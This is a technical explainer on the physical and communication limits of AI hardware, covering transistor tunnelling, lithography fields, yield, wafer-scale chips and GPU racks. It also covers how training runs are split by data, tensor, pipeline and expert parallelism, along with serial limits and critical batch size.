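When the channel is short enough, electrons can tunnel from source to drain even when the transistor is off. A thicker or better insulator can't block them because they tunnel through the channel. The channel's energy barrier is much lower than that of silicon dioxide, so electrons can tunnel over longer distances.

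Suppose the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts high and the effective mass is 0.2. The formula gives a κ of about 1.4 per nanometre, and leakage rises tenfold for every 0.8 nanometres by which the channel is shortened. At room temperature, the share of electrons with enough energy to go over such a barrier is about exp(−15.5), or 2 in 10 million. Tunnelling reaches the same level when the channel is about 5 nanometres long. At 10 nanometres it is nearly a million times weaker. A real barrier is rounded rather than rectangular, so this shows only roughly the channel length at which tunnelling becomes a problem.

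Engineers have two main responses. They can choose a channel material in which electrons have a larger effective mass, although heavier electrons tend to move more slowly when the transistor is on. Or they can stop shortening the channel and stack transistors on top of one another.

The spacing between atoms sets a more distant limit. Markov puts it at one device per nanometre, even for radically different devices. The average transistor in an H100 occupies a square about 100 nanometres on a side, so a single layer could in theory hold 10,000 times as many devices. Tunnelling, heat and the space needed for wires will stop conventional transistors well short of that density.

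### What "2 nm" means and where production stands

The 100-nanometre square is much larger than the name of the H100's process suggests, which manufacturers describe as 5-nanometre class. These names once roughly matched a physical dimension. In 2000, when the industry was making its 180-nanometre generation, Timp and colleagues gave the gate length of current transistors as 180 nanometres. The numbers in the names have kept shrinking since then, but no important part of a "2 nm" transistor has to measure 2 nanometres.

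The density figures also show that process names are not lengths. If the names were lengths, going from 3 to 2 nanometres would multiply the number of transistors per square millimetre by 2.25. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, promised a density increase of only 15 percent for its 2-nanometre process, N2, over N3E, a version of its 3-nanometre process. That corresponds to shrinking each transistor's length and width by about 7 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025), TSMC also promised 25 to 30 percent lower power use, which matters more to a data center than the extra density.

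N2 is TSMC's first process with gates that surround the channel. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that the company began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and planned to start increasing output at five factories in 2026. TSMC said that the share of working chips was improving faster than it had for the 3-nanometre process. Its next process, A16, supplies power from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported in October that TSMC planned volume production of A16 for the second half of 2026.

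Transistors are therefore still improving, but density now rises slowly. At 15 percent per generation, doubling it would take five generations.

### The exposure field

A chipmaker prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto the wafer. The machine exposes one rectangle, moves the wafer and exposes the next. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In current models, the rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm² (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). The H100 die fills 95 percent of that area.

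Finer printing tightens this limit. A lens or mirror can print smaller features if it has a larger numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it focuses. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which allows features about 40 percent narrower. But to keep the existing mask size, the optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5000* confirms that the exposure field is half as large, which leaves 429 mm². Even if every part of a circuit shrank in proportion, transistor density would rise 2.8-fold, but the number of transistors in one exposure would rise only 1.4-fold.

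An H100-sized die is too large for the exposure field of a High-NA lithography machine. A manufacturer can print it in two exposures that meet in the middle, if they line up to within a fraction of a nanometre or so. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that Intel and ASML claim measured alignment is good enough to avoid any penalty. ASML also plans larger masks that would restore the full field, but TechSpot reports that it expects them to be ready for high-volume production only by 2033. TSMC plans to use High-NA machines in volume from 2030, so for several years makers of large accelerators may have to stitch exposures together, use smaller dies or keep using older machines for the critical layers.

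### Defects and yield

Every wafer has defects, such as a dust particle that breaks a wire. If they fall at random with an average density D, a die of area A has AD defects on average. The probability that it has none is

yield = exp(−AD)

Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) cites a reported density of 0.001 defects per square millimetre (0.1 per square centimetre) for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The table gives the formula's results for circuits that fail if they have even one defect.

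| Circuit | Area | Probability of no defect |
|---|---|---|
| Small die | 1 cm² | 90% |
| Die about the size of an H100 | 8 cm² | 45% |
| Undivided circuit twice that size | 16 cm² | 20% |
| Whole 300-millimetre wafer | 707 cm² | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |

Real defects tend to cluster, so large dies have somewhat higher yields than the formula predicts, but not by enough to make a wafer-sized chip practical if every transistor has to work.

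Chipmakers get more usable dies than the formula predicts by including spare parts. An H100 die has 144 processing cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 active, so up to 12 can be defective. A die has about 0.8 defects on average, and the chance that they disable more than 12 cores is negligible. Memory controllers, caches and internal connections take up perhaps half of the area. Even if these parts had no spares, about two-thirds of the dies would be usable, and designers can add spares there too. Yield therefore limits the area that has to be free of defects, which can be much smaller than the area of the chip.

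### Packages with several dies

Manufacturers can also make a larger processor by joining dies after cutting the wafer, as Nvidia does with Blackwell. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre and without spares, 45 percent of 8 cm² dies would work, but only 20 percent of 16 cm² dies. Testing the small dies and joining only the good ones in pairs therefore yields more than twice as many complete processors from the same wafers, if the joining rarely fails.

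Software treats the two dies as one GPU, and Nvidia gives the bandwidth between them as 10 terabytes per second. The package also contains memory, so what is sold as one AI chip is really several connected chips. A specification table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* counts 12 chips in a single Rubin GPU, with each stack of memory dies counted as one.

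### A processor the size of a wafer

The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its Wafer Scale Engine measures 46,225 mm², the same area as 57 H100 dies or 54 exposure fields, and wires cross the boundaries between fields. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 4 trillion transistors, or about 87 million per square millimetre. This density is slightly lower than the H100's, so the WSE-3 Turbo has more transistors only because it is larger.

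At the reported defect density, such a wafer has about 46 defects. Each of its 970,000 cores occupies only 0.05 mm², about a hundredth of an H100 core, so a defect disables very little silicon. The wafer also has spare cores and spare connections between cores. When a core fails, the system substitutes a working one nearby and routes messages around the defect. The first version had 1 to 1.5 percent spare cores, and according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, the company never got a perfect wafer for it.

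Cerebras calculates that defects disable 164 times as much area on a wafer of GPUs as on one of its own wafers. The difference between the finished products is much smaller, with Cerebras activating 93 percent of its cores, or 900,000, and Nvidia 92 percent. Forty-six defects on a wafer can't account for 70,000 inactive cores, so Cerebras presumably has other reasons to leave most of them off. Still, the comparison shows that a wafer-sized chip can match ordinary accelerators in the share of silicon it can use, which the yield formula alone would seem to rule out.

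Making one enormous chip doesn't remove the need for a cluster. The wafer's own memory holds 44 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, the parameters of a 10-trillion-parameter model take up 5,000 gigabytes, so storing them all on the silicon requires 114 wafers. Cerebras's latest system, the CS-4, joins three wafers in a rack, and the company also offers direct links between racks (Cerebras, 2026).

Making the chip larger also makes it harder to get data in and out. Markov notes that a chip's capacity grows with its area, while its external connections may be limited to its perimeter. Compared with an H100 die, the wafer has about 57 times the area but only 7.5 times the perimeter.

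### A rack of 72 GPUs

Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs through switches so that each can exchange data with any other. Nvidia gives the bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and 260 for the rack, though a separate Nvidia specification table lists 3 and 216. The rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold four copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model.

Each GPU in the rack can directly read and write the memory of the others, and the switches can add up numbers from several GPUs while passing data between them. Developers often use such a rack as one large accelerator and split the arithmetic of a single layer across its GPUs. The rack is less unified than a Blackwell package because the software still has to decide which GPU stores which data.

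Connections that leave the rack are slower. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second for each GPU. If that figure is for one direction, as is usual for network cards, a GPU can exchange data nine times as fast within its rack as with other racks.

### Bandwidth and latency at each boundary

If a chip were fundamentally different from a cluster, communication should slow abruptly at the edge of the silicon, as it seems to for the wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists 53.5 petabytes per second for connections inside the wafer and 300 gigabytes per second for those that leave it, a ratio of almost 180,000.

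The larger number, however, is a total for the short links of 900,000 cores, or about 59 gigabytes per second for each core. Data that travels far has to use many of these links in turn, so a fairer test is how much data can cross a line through the middle of the machine. The cores form a grid of about 950 by 950. If each core divides its bandwidth equally among four neighbours, the 950 links across the middle carry about 14 terabytes per second. The rack's figure is about 130 terabytes per second, from 36 GPUs at 3.6 terabytes per second each. Even if the wafer estimate is too low by a factor of two or three, the rack has the faster connection between its halves.

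| Connection | Terabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Between the halves of a Vera Rubin rack | 130 |
| Between a Rubin GPU and its own memory | 22 |
| Between the halves of a WSE-3 Turbo (estimate) | 14 |
| Between the two dies of a Blackwell GPU | 10 |
| Between a Rubin GPU and the rest of its rack | 3.6 |
| Between a Rubin GPU and other racks, both directions | 0.4 |
| Between a WSE-3 Turbo and other machines | 0.3 |

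The wafer is still far better at moving data between neighbouring cores, and the memory spread among its cores supplies 43 petabytes per second. The wafer therefore suits work in which most data travels a short distance. The table also shows that bandwidth is not always lowest at the edge of a die. Data moves between Blackwell's two dies nearly three times as fast as between a Rubin GPU and its neighbours in the rack.

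Latency follows a similar pattern. Markov points out that a signal can't cross even a single die within one clock cycle. An accelerator typically waits several hundred nanoseconds for data from its own memory. If a message on the wafer takes about a nanosecond to pass each core, it takes about a microsecond to cross the wafer. Cerebras says that a message between two wafers in the CS-4 takes as little as 2 microseconds, down from 5 in the previous system. In a GPU rack, two metres of cable add about 10 nanoseconds, but switches and software usually bring the total delay to around a microsecond.

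Chips and clusters differ sharply in some ways. A die is one piece of silicon, while a rack holds many separate pieces, and a technician can replace a failed GPU but not a failed core inside it. These differences affect manufacturing, repair and programming, but they don't produce an equally sharp change in communication speed. Chips and clusters differ by degree in how fast their parts communicate, and a designer can move the boundary between them.

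A wafer-sized chip has about 50 times as many transistors as an H100, which weakens the idea that a single chip has one fixed limit. The parts of a single chip already have to wait for one another, so clusters don't introduce an entirely new obstacle, but the waits waste more computation as data travels further. At its peak 16-bit rate of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a Rubin GPU performs about 180 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its own memory, about 1,100 for a byte exchanged with the rest of the rack, and about 10,000 for a byte exchanged with other racks. If a task requires fewer operations per byte than the figure for the connection it uses, the GPU spends part of its time waiting.

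## How a training run is divided among machines

How many operations an accelerator performs for each byte it receives depends on how the developer divides the work. A developer can split the batch, the matrices, the layers, or the specialised sub-networks that some models contain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, argue that no other basic method exists. A single matrix multiplication can be cut only along the batch or along the sides of the parameter matrix, so any further division has to give different multiplications to different machines. (Developers also split long texts between machines, which the paper treats as a form of splitting the batch.)

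### A small example

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer represents each token by a list of numbers, the activations, and multiplies that list by a matrix of parameters. Suppose each token has two activations and the matrix has four parameters:

first output = 1 × first input + 3 × second input

second output = 2 × first input + 1 × second input

A batch of four tokens then gives these results:

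| Token | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 8, 6 |

In a large model, the lists have about 10,000 numbers and the batch has millions of tokens, but two machines, A and B, can share the work in the same ways.

### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

In data parallelism, each machine has a copy of the whole matrix and takes part of the batch. Machine A processes tokens 1 and 2, and machine B processes tokens 3 and 4. They don't exchange any data during the forward pass.

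The machines do have to communicate in the backward pass. A parameter's gradient, which measures its effect on the error, is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. For the parameter that links the first input to the first output, each token contributes its first input multiplied by an error signal for its first output. With first inputs of 1, 3, 0 and 2 and error signals of 2, 1, −1 and 1, the four tokens contribute 2, 3, 0 and 2. A computes a sum of 5 and B a sum of 2, but both must use the total of 7 to keep their copies of the matrix identical.

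An exchange that leaves every machine with the total is an all-reduce. Its minimum cost follows from counting messages. Suppose N machines each hold a partial sum, and each message carries one number (a "word"), the sum of whatever its sender has accumulated so far. No machine can have the total before the machines have received N − 1 messages, because the other N − 1 machines all have to contribute. At that point only one machine has the total, and the remaining N − 1 need at least one more message each. Together the machines receive at least 2(N − 1) words, which is

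2(N − 1)/N words per machine for each word summed.

This is 1 word for two machines, 1.75 for eight and almost 2 for a thousand.

A simple procedure achieves this minimum. The machines divide the list of gradients into N equal parts, and each machine collects the others' partial sums for one part and adds them to its own. It then sends the totals for that part to all the others. In the example, A totals two of the four gradients and B the other two. Each machine receives two partial sums and later two totals, which is one word per gradient. Network switches that add up numbers in transit can cut the accelerators' traffic by about half.

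Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the time for an all-reduce as

time = 2(N − 1)/N × M/B + 2(N − 1)α

where M is the amount of data each machine holds, B is the bandwidth and α is the latency of one message. For 2 gigabytes of gradients, a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second and a latency of 5 microseconds, the first term is about 80 milliseconds however many machines take part. The second term is 1.3 milliseconds for 128 machines and 100 milliseconds for 10,000. This formula assumes that the machines pass data around a ring. Other arrangements need fewer successive messages, so latency doesn't have to grow this fast.

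Adding machines therefore barely changes how much data each one receives, but it reduces the arithmetic each one does between exchanges. In each step, a machine performs about 6 FLOP per parameter for each of its tokens and receives about 2 words per parameter, which works out to 3 FLOP per word received for each token. An H100 that receives 50 gigabytes per second over the network, or 25 billion 16-bit words, has to perform 40,000 FLOP per word to run at its peak rate, so it needs about 13,000 tokens in every step. A batch of 4 million tokens, the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, is enough for only about 300 such machines.

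This estimate already assumes that the exchange overlaps with computation, which is possible because the last layers' gradients are ready while the machine is still working on earlier layers. A larger batch would keep more machines busy, but above the critical batch size, extra tokens bring sharply diminishing returns.

Memory is a more immediate obstacle. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 12,900 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. The parameters take up 810 gigabytes. The rest is gradients, activations saved for the backward pass, and running averages that the update rule keeps for every parameter. Data-parallel machines can divide the running averages without extra traffic, because each machine updates only the parameters whose gradients it has totalled, then sends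 out the new parameters instead of the totals. But the remaining data is far too large for one accelerator.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix between machines, for example by outputs. Machine A calculates the first output for all four tokens using the parameters 1 and 3, while machine B calculates the second using 2 and 1. Both machines need every token's inputs, and each produces half of every token's outputs.

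The other way is to divide the matrix by inputs. A takes each token's first input and B takes the second. For token 1, A computes (1, 2) and B computes (6, 2). The answer is the sum, (7, 4), so the machines need an all-reduce to add their results.

Layers often contain matrices in pairs. Developers divide the first matrix by outputs and the second by inputs, so each machine already has the results of the first multiplication that it needs for the second. Each pair needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, and each all-reduce covers the activations of every token. If N machines share the layer, each receives a total of 4(N − 1)/N words per token for each number in the token's list of activations.

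As with data parallelism, the traffic per machine stays almost constant as N grows, while each machine's arithmetic falls in proportion to 1/N. With many machines, it is better to split each matrix along both dimensions, because the traffic per machine then falls in proportion to 1/√N, though still more slowly than the arithmetic does.

The exchange also happens far more often, and the next multiplication usually can't start until the exchange finishes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite Falcon-180B, a model whose lists have 12,288 numbers and grow to 49,152 between the two matrices of a pair. Its developers split these matrices eight ways, and at those sizes each accelerator performs about 21,000 FLOP for every word it receives. At peak speed, an H100 can perform about 4,400 FLOP in the time it takes to receive one word over the 450-gigabyte-per-second links inside an eight-GPU server, and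 about 40,000 over the 50-gigabyte-per-second network between servers. Communication would therefore take about a fifth as long as the arithmetic if the matrices were split within one server, but nearly twice as long as the arithmetic if they were split across several.

### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds different layers. If the example has a second layer, machine A can hold the first matrix and machine B the second. A calculates (7, 4) for token 1 and sends the two numbers to B. In the backward pass, B sends two numbers back to A.

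Dividing a model into a pipeline takes very little communication. A machine in the middle of the pipeline receives two lists per token, one of activations in the forward pass and one of gradients in the backward pass, no matter how many machines there are. With tensor parallelism, if eight machines shared a model with 100 pairs of matrices, each would receive 350 lists per token.

The disadvantage is idle time. If A processes all four tokens before sending anything, B has nothing to do until A has finished, and A then waits for B. Each machine is idle half the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that A can work on token 2 while B works on token 1. With p stages and m microbatches of equal length, the last stage waits p − 1 turns for its first microbatch and then works for m turns. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so the idle fraction is

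(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

Two stages and four microbatches give 1/5, or 20 percent. A 16-stage pipeline needs many more microbatches:

| Microbatches | Idle time with 16 stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 19% |
| 256 | 6% |

Interleaving reduces idle time without adding microbatches. In a 128-layer model with 16 stages, the first machine could hold layers 1 to 4 and 65 to 68 instead of layers 1 to 8. Each microbatch then passes through the pipeline twice, spending half as long at each machine on each pass, so the last machine starts sooner. If each machine holds *i* separate groups of layers, the idle fraction becomes (p − 1)/(p − 1 + im), and activations cross between machines about *i* times as often. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes training a model on about 6,000 Huawei Ascend processors, reports that interleaving cut idle time from 18.98 to 10.49 percent. With 16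 stages and 64 microbatches, the formula gives almost exactly these values for one and two groups of layers per machine, respectively.

A newer schedule can eliminate the idle time. In the backward pass, a machine calculates gradients for its activations and gradients for its parameters. The previous stage can't proceed without the activation gradients, but the parameter gradients aren't used until the update at the end of the step. A machine can therefore send the activation gradients first and calculate the parameter gradients when it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this requires at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages, or 31 for 16 stages, and about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule.

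### Expert parallelism

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but the cluster still has to store all the experts.

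Expert parallelism puts different experts on different machines. Suppose A holds the matrix from the example as one expert and B holds another. Tokens 1 and 2 start on A, and tokens 3 and 4 on B. If the router assigns tokens 1 and 4 to A's expert and the other two to B's, A has to send token 2 to B, and B has to send token 4 to A. After the calculation, the results for both tokens return to the machines where the tokens started. An exchange in which every machine may send different data to every other is called an all-to-all. Each expert layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

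In one all-to-all, each machine sends about

T × K × h × (N − 1)/N words

where T is the number of tokens on the machine, K is the number of experts per token and h is the length of the list. The amount for a given number of tokens approaches a ceiling as N grows. However, more of the traffic has to use slow links. If eight machines share the experts and all are GPUs in one server, nothing leaves the server. If 64 GPUs in eight servers share them, seven-eighths of the possible destinations are in other servers. *Piper* (2026) measured all-to-all bandwidth on 2 to 64 GPUs and found that it dropped sharply as soon as the exchange involved more than one server. For models like DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA says that these exchanges can take up to 60 percent of training time if engineers do not optimise them.

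Some of this traffic is unnecessary. In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied expert parallelism on the American supercomputer Frontier, whose links carry up to 200 gigabytes per second inside a server but only 25 between servers. When a router picks several experts in the same server, existing software sends a separate copy of the token to each one. In a model with 256 experts and eight per token, up to 75 percent of the copies were redundant. Their system sends one copy to the server and duplicates it there.

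The router can also send far more tokens to some experts than to others. The machines holding the popular experts then take longer, and the rest must wait. Training software tries to even out the load, but doing so too strictly would override the router's choices.

### Arithmetic intensity

Dividing a multiplication into smaller pieces also makes it harder for an accelerator to get data from its own memory fast enough. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved. The papers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one multiply-add, which equals two FLOP.

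The four-token example needs 16 multiply-adds. The accelerator reads eight inputs and four parameters and writes eight outputs, so it moves 20 numbers and performs 0.8 multiply-adds per number. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory supplies 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it needs about 299 multiply-adds per byte to run at full speed.

Larger matrices reach this figure because the accelerator uses each number many times after reading it. If a multiplication has M tokens, K inputs and N outputs (here N is a length rather than a number of machines), it takes MKN multiply-adds and moves at least MK + KN + MN bytes. The intensity is

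1 / (1/M + 1/K + 1/N)

For M = K = N, this equals 299 when each side is about 896. With smaller pieces, the H100 spends part of its time waiting for data from memory.

The shape of the pieces matters as well as their size, as the table shows for a multiplication with 4,096 each of tokens, inputs and outputs.

| Division | Piece for each H100 | Multiply-adds per byte | Highest possible utilisation |
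|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,365 | 100% |
| 8 ways along one side | 512 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 410 | 100% |
| 64 ways along one side | 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 62 | 21% |
| 4 ways along each of three sides | 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 341 | 100% |

In the last two rows, 64 accelerators each do the same amount of arithmetic. A thin slice has more surface than a cube of the same volume, so its accelerator has to read more data. Thin slices also require more data to be sent between accelerators. The formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give 2.1 billion words for the thin slices and 0.3 billion for the cubes over the forward and backward passes.

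Arithmetic intensity also limits the use of microbatches. Suppose 128 data-parallel copies of a model share a batch of 4 million tokens, so each copy gets about 32,000. Cutting these into 256 microbatches would reduce the idle time of a 16-stage pipeline to 6 percent, but each microbatch would have only about 128 tokens. Even with matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, an H100 would reach no more than about 42 percent of its 8-bit peak. Low arithmetic intensity is also a problem for experts, because each receives only some of the tokens and its matrices are often small. If a developer splits an expert's 2,048-wide matrix eight ways, each piece is only 256 numbers wide.

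### Why developers combine the methods

Cutting a multiplication into cubes combines data parallelism, which divides the tokens, with tensor parallelism, which divides the inputs and outputs. Combining methods also raises the number of accelerators that can share one batch. The earlier limit of about 300 H100s assumed that each held a full copy of the model. If each copy is spread over 64 accelerators, every accelerator has 1/64 of the copy's arithmetic and 1/64 of its gradients, so the ratio of arithmetic to gradients stays the same. About 19,000 accelerators could then share the same batch before the gradient exchange slowed them down.

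The methods need very different amounts of communication. The table below shows how much data all the machines together receive in one step, for P parameters, L pairs of matrices, a batch of b tokens, lists of length h and K experts per token. The last column applies the formulas to eight machines, a batch of 4 million tokens and a 121-billion-parameter model with 100 pairs of matrices, each the same size as those in Falcon-180B. The expert row assumes a model with lists of the same length and eight experts per token.

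| Method | What the machines exchange | Words per step | Example, trillions of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | 2P(N − 1) | 1.7 |
| Tensor | Activations, at every pair | 4Lbh(N − 1) | 138 |
| Pipeline | Activations, between stages | 2bh(N − 1) | 0.7 |
| Expert | Activations, at every expert layer | 4KLbh(N − 1)/N | 138 |

Tensor and expert parallelism need about 80 times as much communication as data parallelism here, and about 200 times as much as pipeline parallelism. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to keep both within a group of GPUs that share fast links, usually one eight-GPU server or, in newer systems, a 72-GPU rack. Pipeline and data parallelism can then connect the groups over the slower network. The Ascend run followed this pattern. It split matrices eight ways over the fast links inside each server, used 16 pipeline stages, and divided the experts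 among groups of four processors. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller model from the same family. Its developers reduced the expert groups to two processors to cut communication, which was possible because there was enough memory.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if network traffic were the only consideration, the degrees of data and pipeline parallelism in a large cluster should each grow with the fourth root of the number of accelerators, and the degree of tensor parallelism with the square root. A cluster 16 times as large would then have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many pieces per matrix. Latency, memory and idle time change these proportions, but increasing several kinds of parallelism together is generally still better than increasing only one.

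The same accelerators can also form different groups for different layers. Attention layers, which let tokens draw on information from one another, have matrices large enough to split efficiently, while the experts' matrices are too small. NVIDIA's software lets a developer use tensor parallelism for the attention layers and expert parallelism for the experts, as long as the pipeline stages are the same for both.

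### The layout of A.X K1

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) documents the South Korean company's complete training run for a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. The run took about 73 days, starting on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and moving to 1,536 after several days. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but more memory.

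| Method | Degree on 1,536 GPUs | What each GPU has |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 16 | About 4 of the 61 layers |
| Expert | 8 | 24 of the 192 experts in each of its expert layers |
| Tensor | 1 (not used) | Whole matrices |
| Data | 96 (1,536 ÷ 16) | 1/96 of the batch |

The eight GPUs that share the experts all belong to the data-parallel group of 96, so dividing the experts among them does not increase the total number of GPUs. For most of the run, each step used 18,432 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 192 sequences for each of the 96 pipelines. If every sequence is one microbatch, a simple schedule leaves the GPUs idle for 15/207 of the time, or about 7 percent. For longer texts, SK Telecom also split each sequence among four or eight GPUs.

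An earlier layout used 32-GPU expert groups and eight pipeline stages. In tests on 64 servers, each GPU achieved only 95 trillion FLOP/s. Reducing the groups to eight GPUs, which fit in one standard server, and doubling the stages to 16 raised this to 261 trillion. Each GPU then stored four times as many experts per layer but half as many layers, because the pipeline was longer. The total arithmetic stayed the same, so the 2.7-fold gain came from the layout. Using 8-bit numbers and merging some operations raised the rate to 302 trillion.

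That is about 30 percent of the H200's 16-bit peak, or 15 percent of its 8-bit peak. The average over the whole run was lower, at about 190 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 19 percent of the 16-bit peak. This estimate assumes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which comes to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 9.26 trillion tokens in the three training stages, divided among 1,536 GPUs over 73 days. It leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, and interruptions and slower early settings probably explain part of the gap. SK Telecom had planned to use 1,024 GPUs at 384 trillion FLOP/s each, and it added 512 more when the measured speed fell short.

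SK Telecom attributes the poor result with large expert groups to its cloud network and warns against generalising from it. In an NVIDIA benchmark, 1,024 H100s ran DeepSeek-V3 with expert groups of 64 GPUs, each spread across eight servers. They still achieved 368 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 18 percent of the 8-bit peak. With ordinary all-to-all software, communication would have taken nearly half of each step, so the engineers used faster software and overlapped the exchanges with computation.

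The same benchmark on 256 newer GB200 GPUs kept each expert group inside a 72-GPU rack and achieved 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Utilisation rose only to about 21 percent, because the newer GPU has a much higher peak. The network was no longer the main source of delay, which now came from the CPUs that issue the GPUs' instructions. Both runs of the benchmark forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which a real training run can't do.

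## Serial steps and the largest useful cluster

The number of accelerators a training run can use depends on how much of the run has to happen in sequence. Adding accelerators speeds up only the work that developers can divide among them.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program does little for the program as a whole. Suppose that a share s of a job's running time on one machine is serial, meaning that nobody can divide it, and that the rest divides perfectly among N machines. Amdahl's law is then

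speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 99 percent of the job is parallel, the serial fraction s is 0.01 and the speed-up can never exceed 100. A hundred machines finish the job 50 times as fast as one. With 1,000 machines it runs 91 times as fast, and with 10,000 it runs 99 times as fast, so the last 9,000 machines increase the speed by only 9 percent.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a larger machine usually give it a larger problem. Suppose that the serial part takes the same time however large the problem is, and that the parallel part grows with the machine. If s is now the serial share of the running time on N machines, one machine would need longer by a factor of

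scaled speed-up = s + (1 − s)N

With s = 0.01, a thousand machines do 990 times as much work as one machine does in the same time. Markov gives the example of web search, where a company can add servers as the web grows and still answer each query just as quickly.

Amdahl's law applies to strong scaling, in which a developer adds machines to finish a fixed task sooner, while Gustafson's law applies to weak scaling, in which the task grows with the number of machines. AI developers mostly do weak scaling, because they use larger clusters to train larger models on more data. But Gustafson's law assumes that the serial part of a task stays the same length as the task grows, and in a larger training run the serial part is longer.

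### What stays serial in training

Training has to work through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and each step needs the parameters from the step before.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a model to L layers with two matrix multiplications each. A training step then contains a chain of at least 4L multiplications, two per layer in each direction. (The parameter gradients don't lengthen the chain, because no other layer has to wait for them.) Over a whole run, the length of the chain is

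4 × layers × (tokens ÷ batch size)

For 100 layers, 10 trillion tokens and a batch size of 4 million, this comes to 2.5 million steps and a billion successive multiplications. A 100-day run leaves almost 9 milliseconds for each, which is plenty today. A developer can make each multiplication faster by splitting the matrices among more machines, but the number of successive multiplications stays the same. To reduce it without using less data, the developer has to use fewer layers or process more tokens in each step.

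### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Larger batches help because each training step uses only an estimate of the ideal gradient. The ideal gradient would be an average over all possible text, while the computer averages over only the tokens in the batch. Adding tokens makes the estimate less noisy, but once it is nearly exact, more tokens improve it very little.

A model with a single parameter shows where the returns start to fall. Let g be the true gradient, and let the gradients of individual tokens scatter around it with variance v. The average over b tokens then has variance v/b. If the update moves the parameter by ε times the estimated gradient, the loss falls on average by

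εg² − ½cε²(g² + v/b)

where c measures how quickly the slope itself changes. With the best choice of ε, the reduction is

(g²/2c) / (1 + (v/g²)/b)

One step can't reduce the loss by more than g²/2c, however large the batch. The critical batch size, v/g² tokens, achieves half of this maximum. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula of the same form in 2018 for models with many parameters. The critical batch size rises during training because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, so scatter makes up more of the measured gradient.

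For a whole run that has to reach a given loss, the corresponding relations are

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

| Batch size relative to the critical size | Steps relative to the minimum | Tokens relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Three times | 1.3 | 4 |
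| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

The formula for steps has the same structure as Amdahl's law. The minimum number of steps is the serial part, and the rest shrinks as the batch grows. Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of steps by 45 percent but takes 5.5 times as much data and arithmetic.

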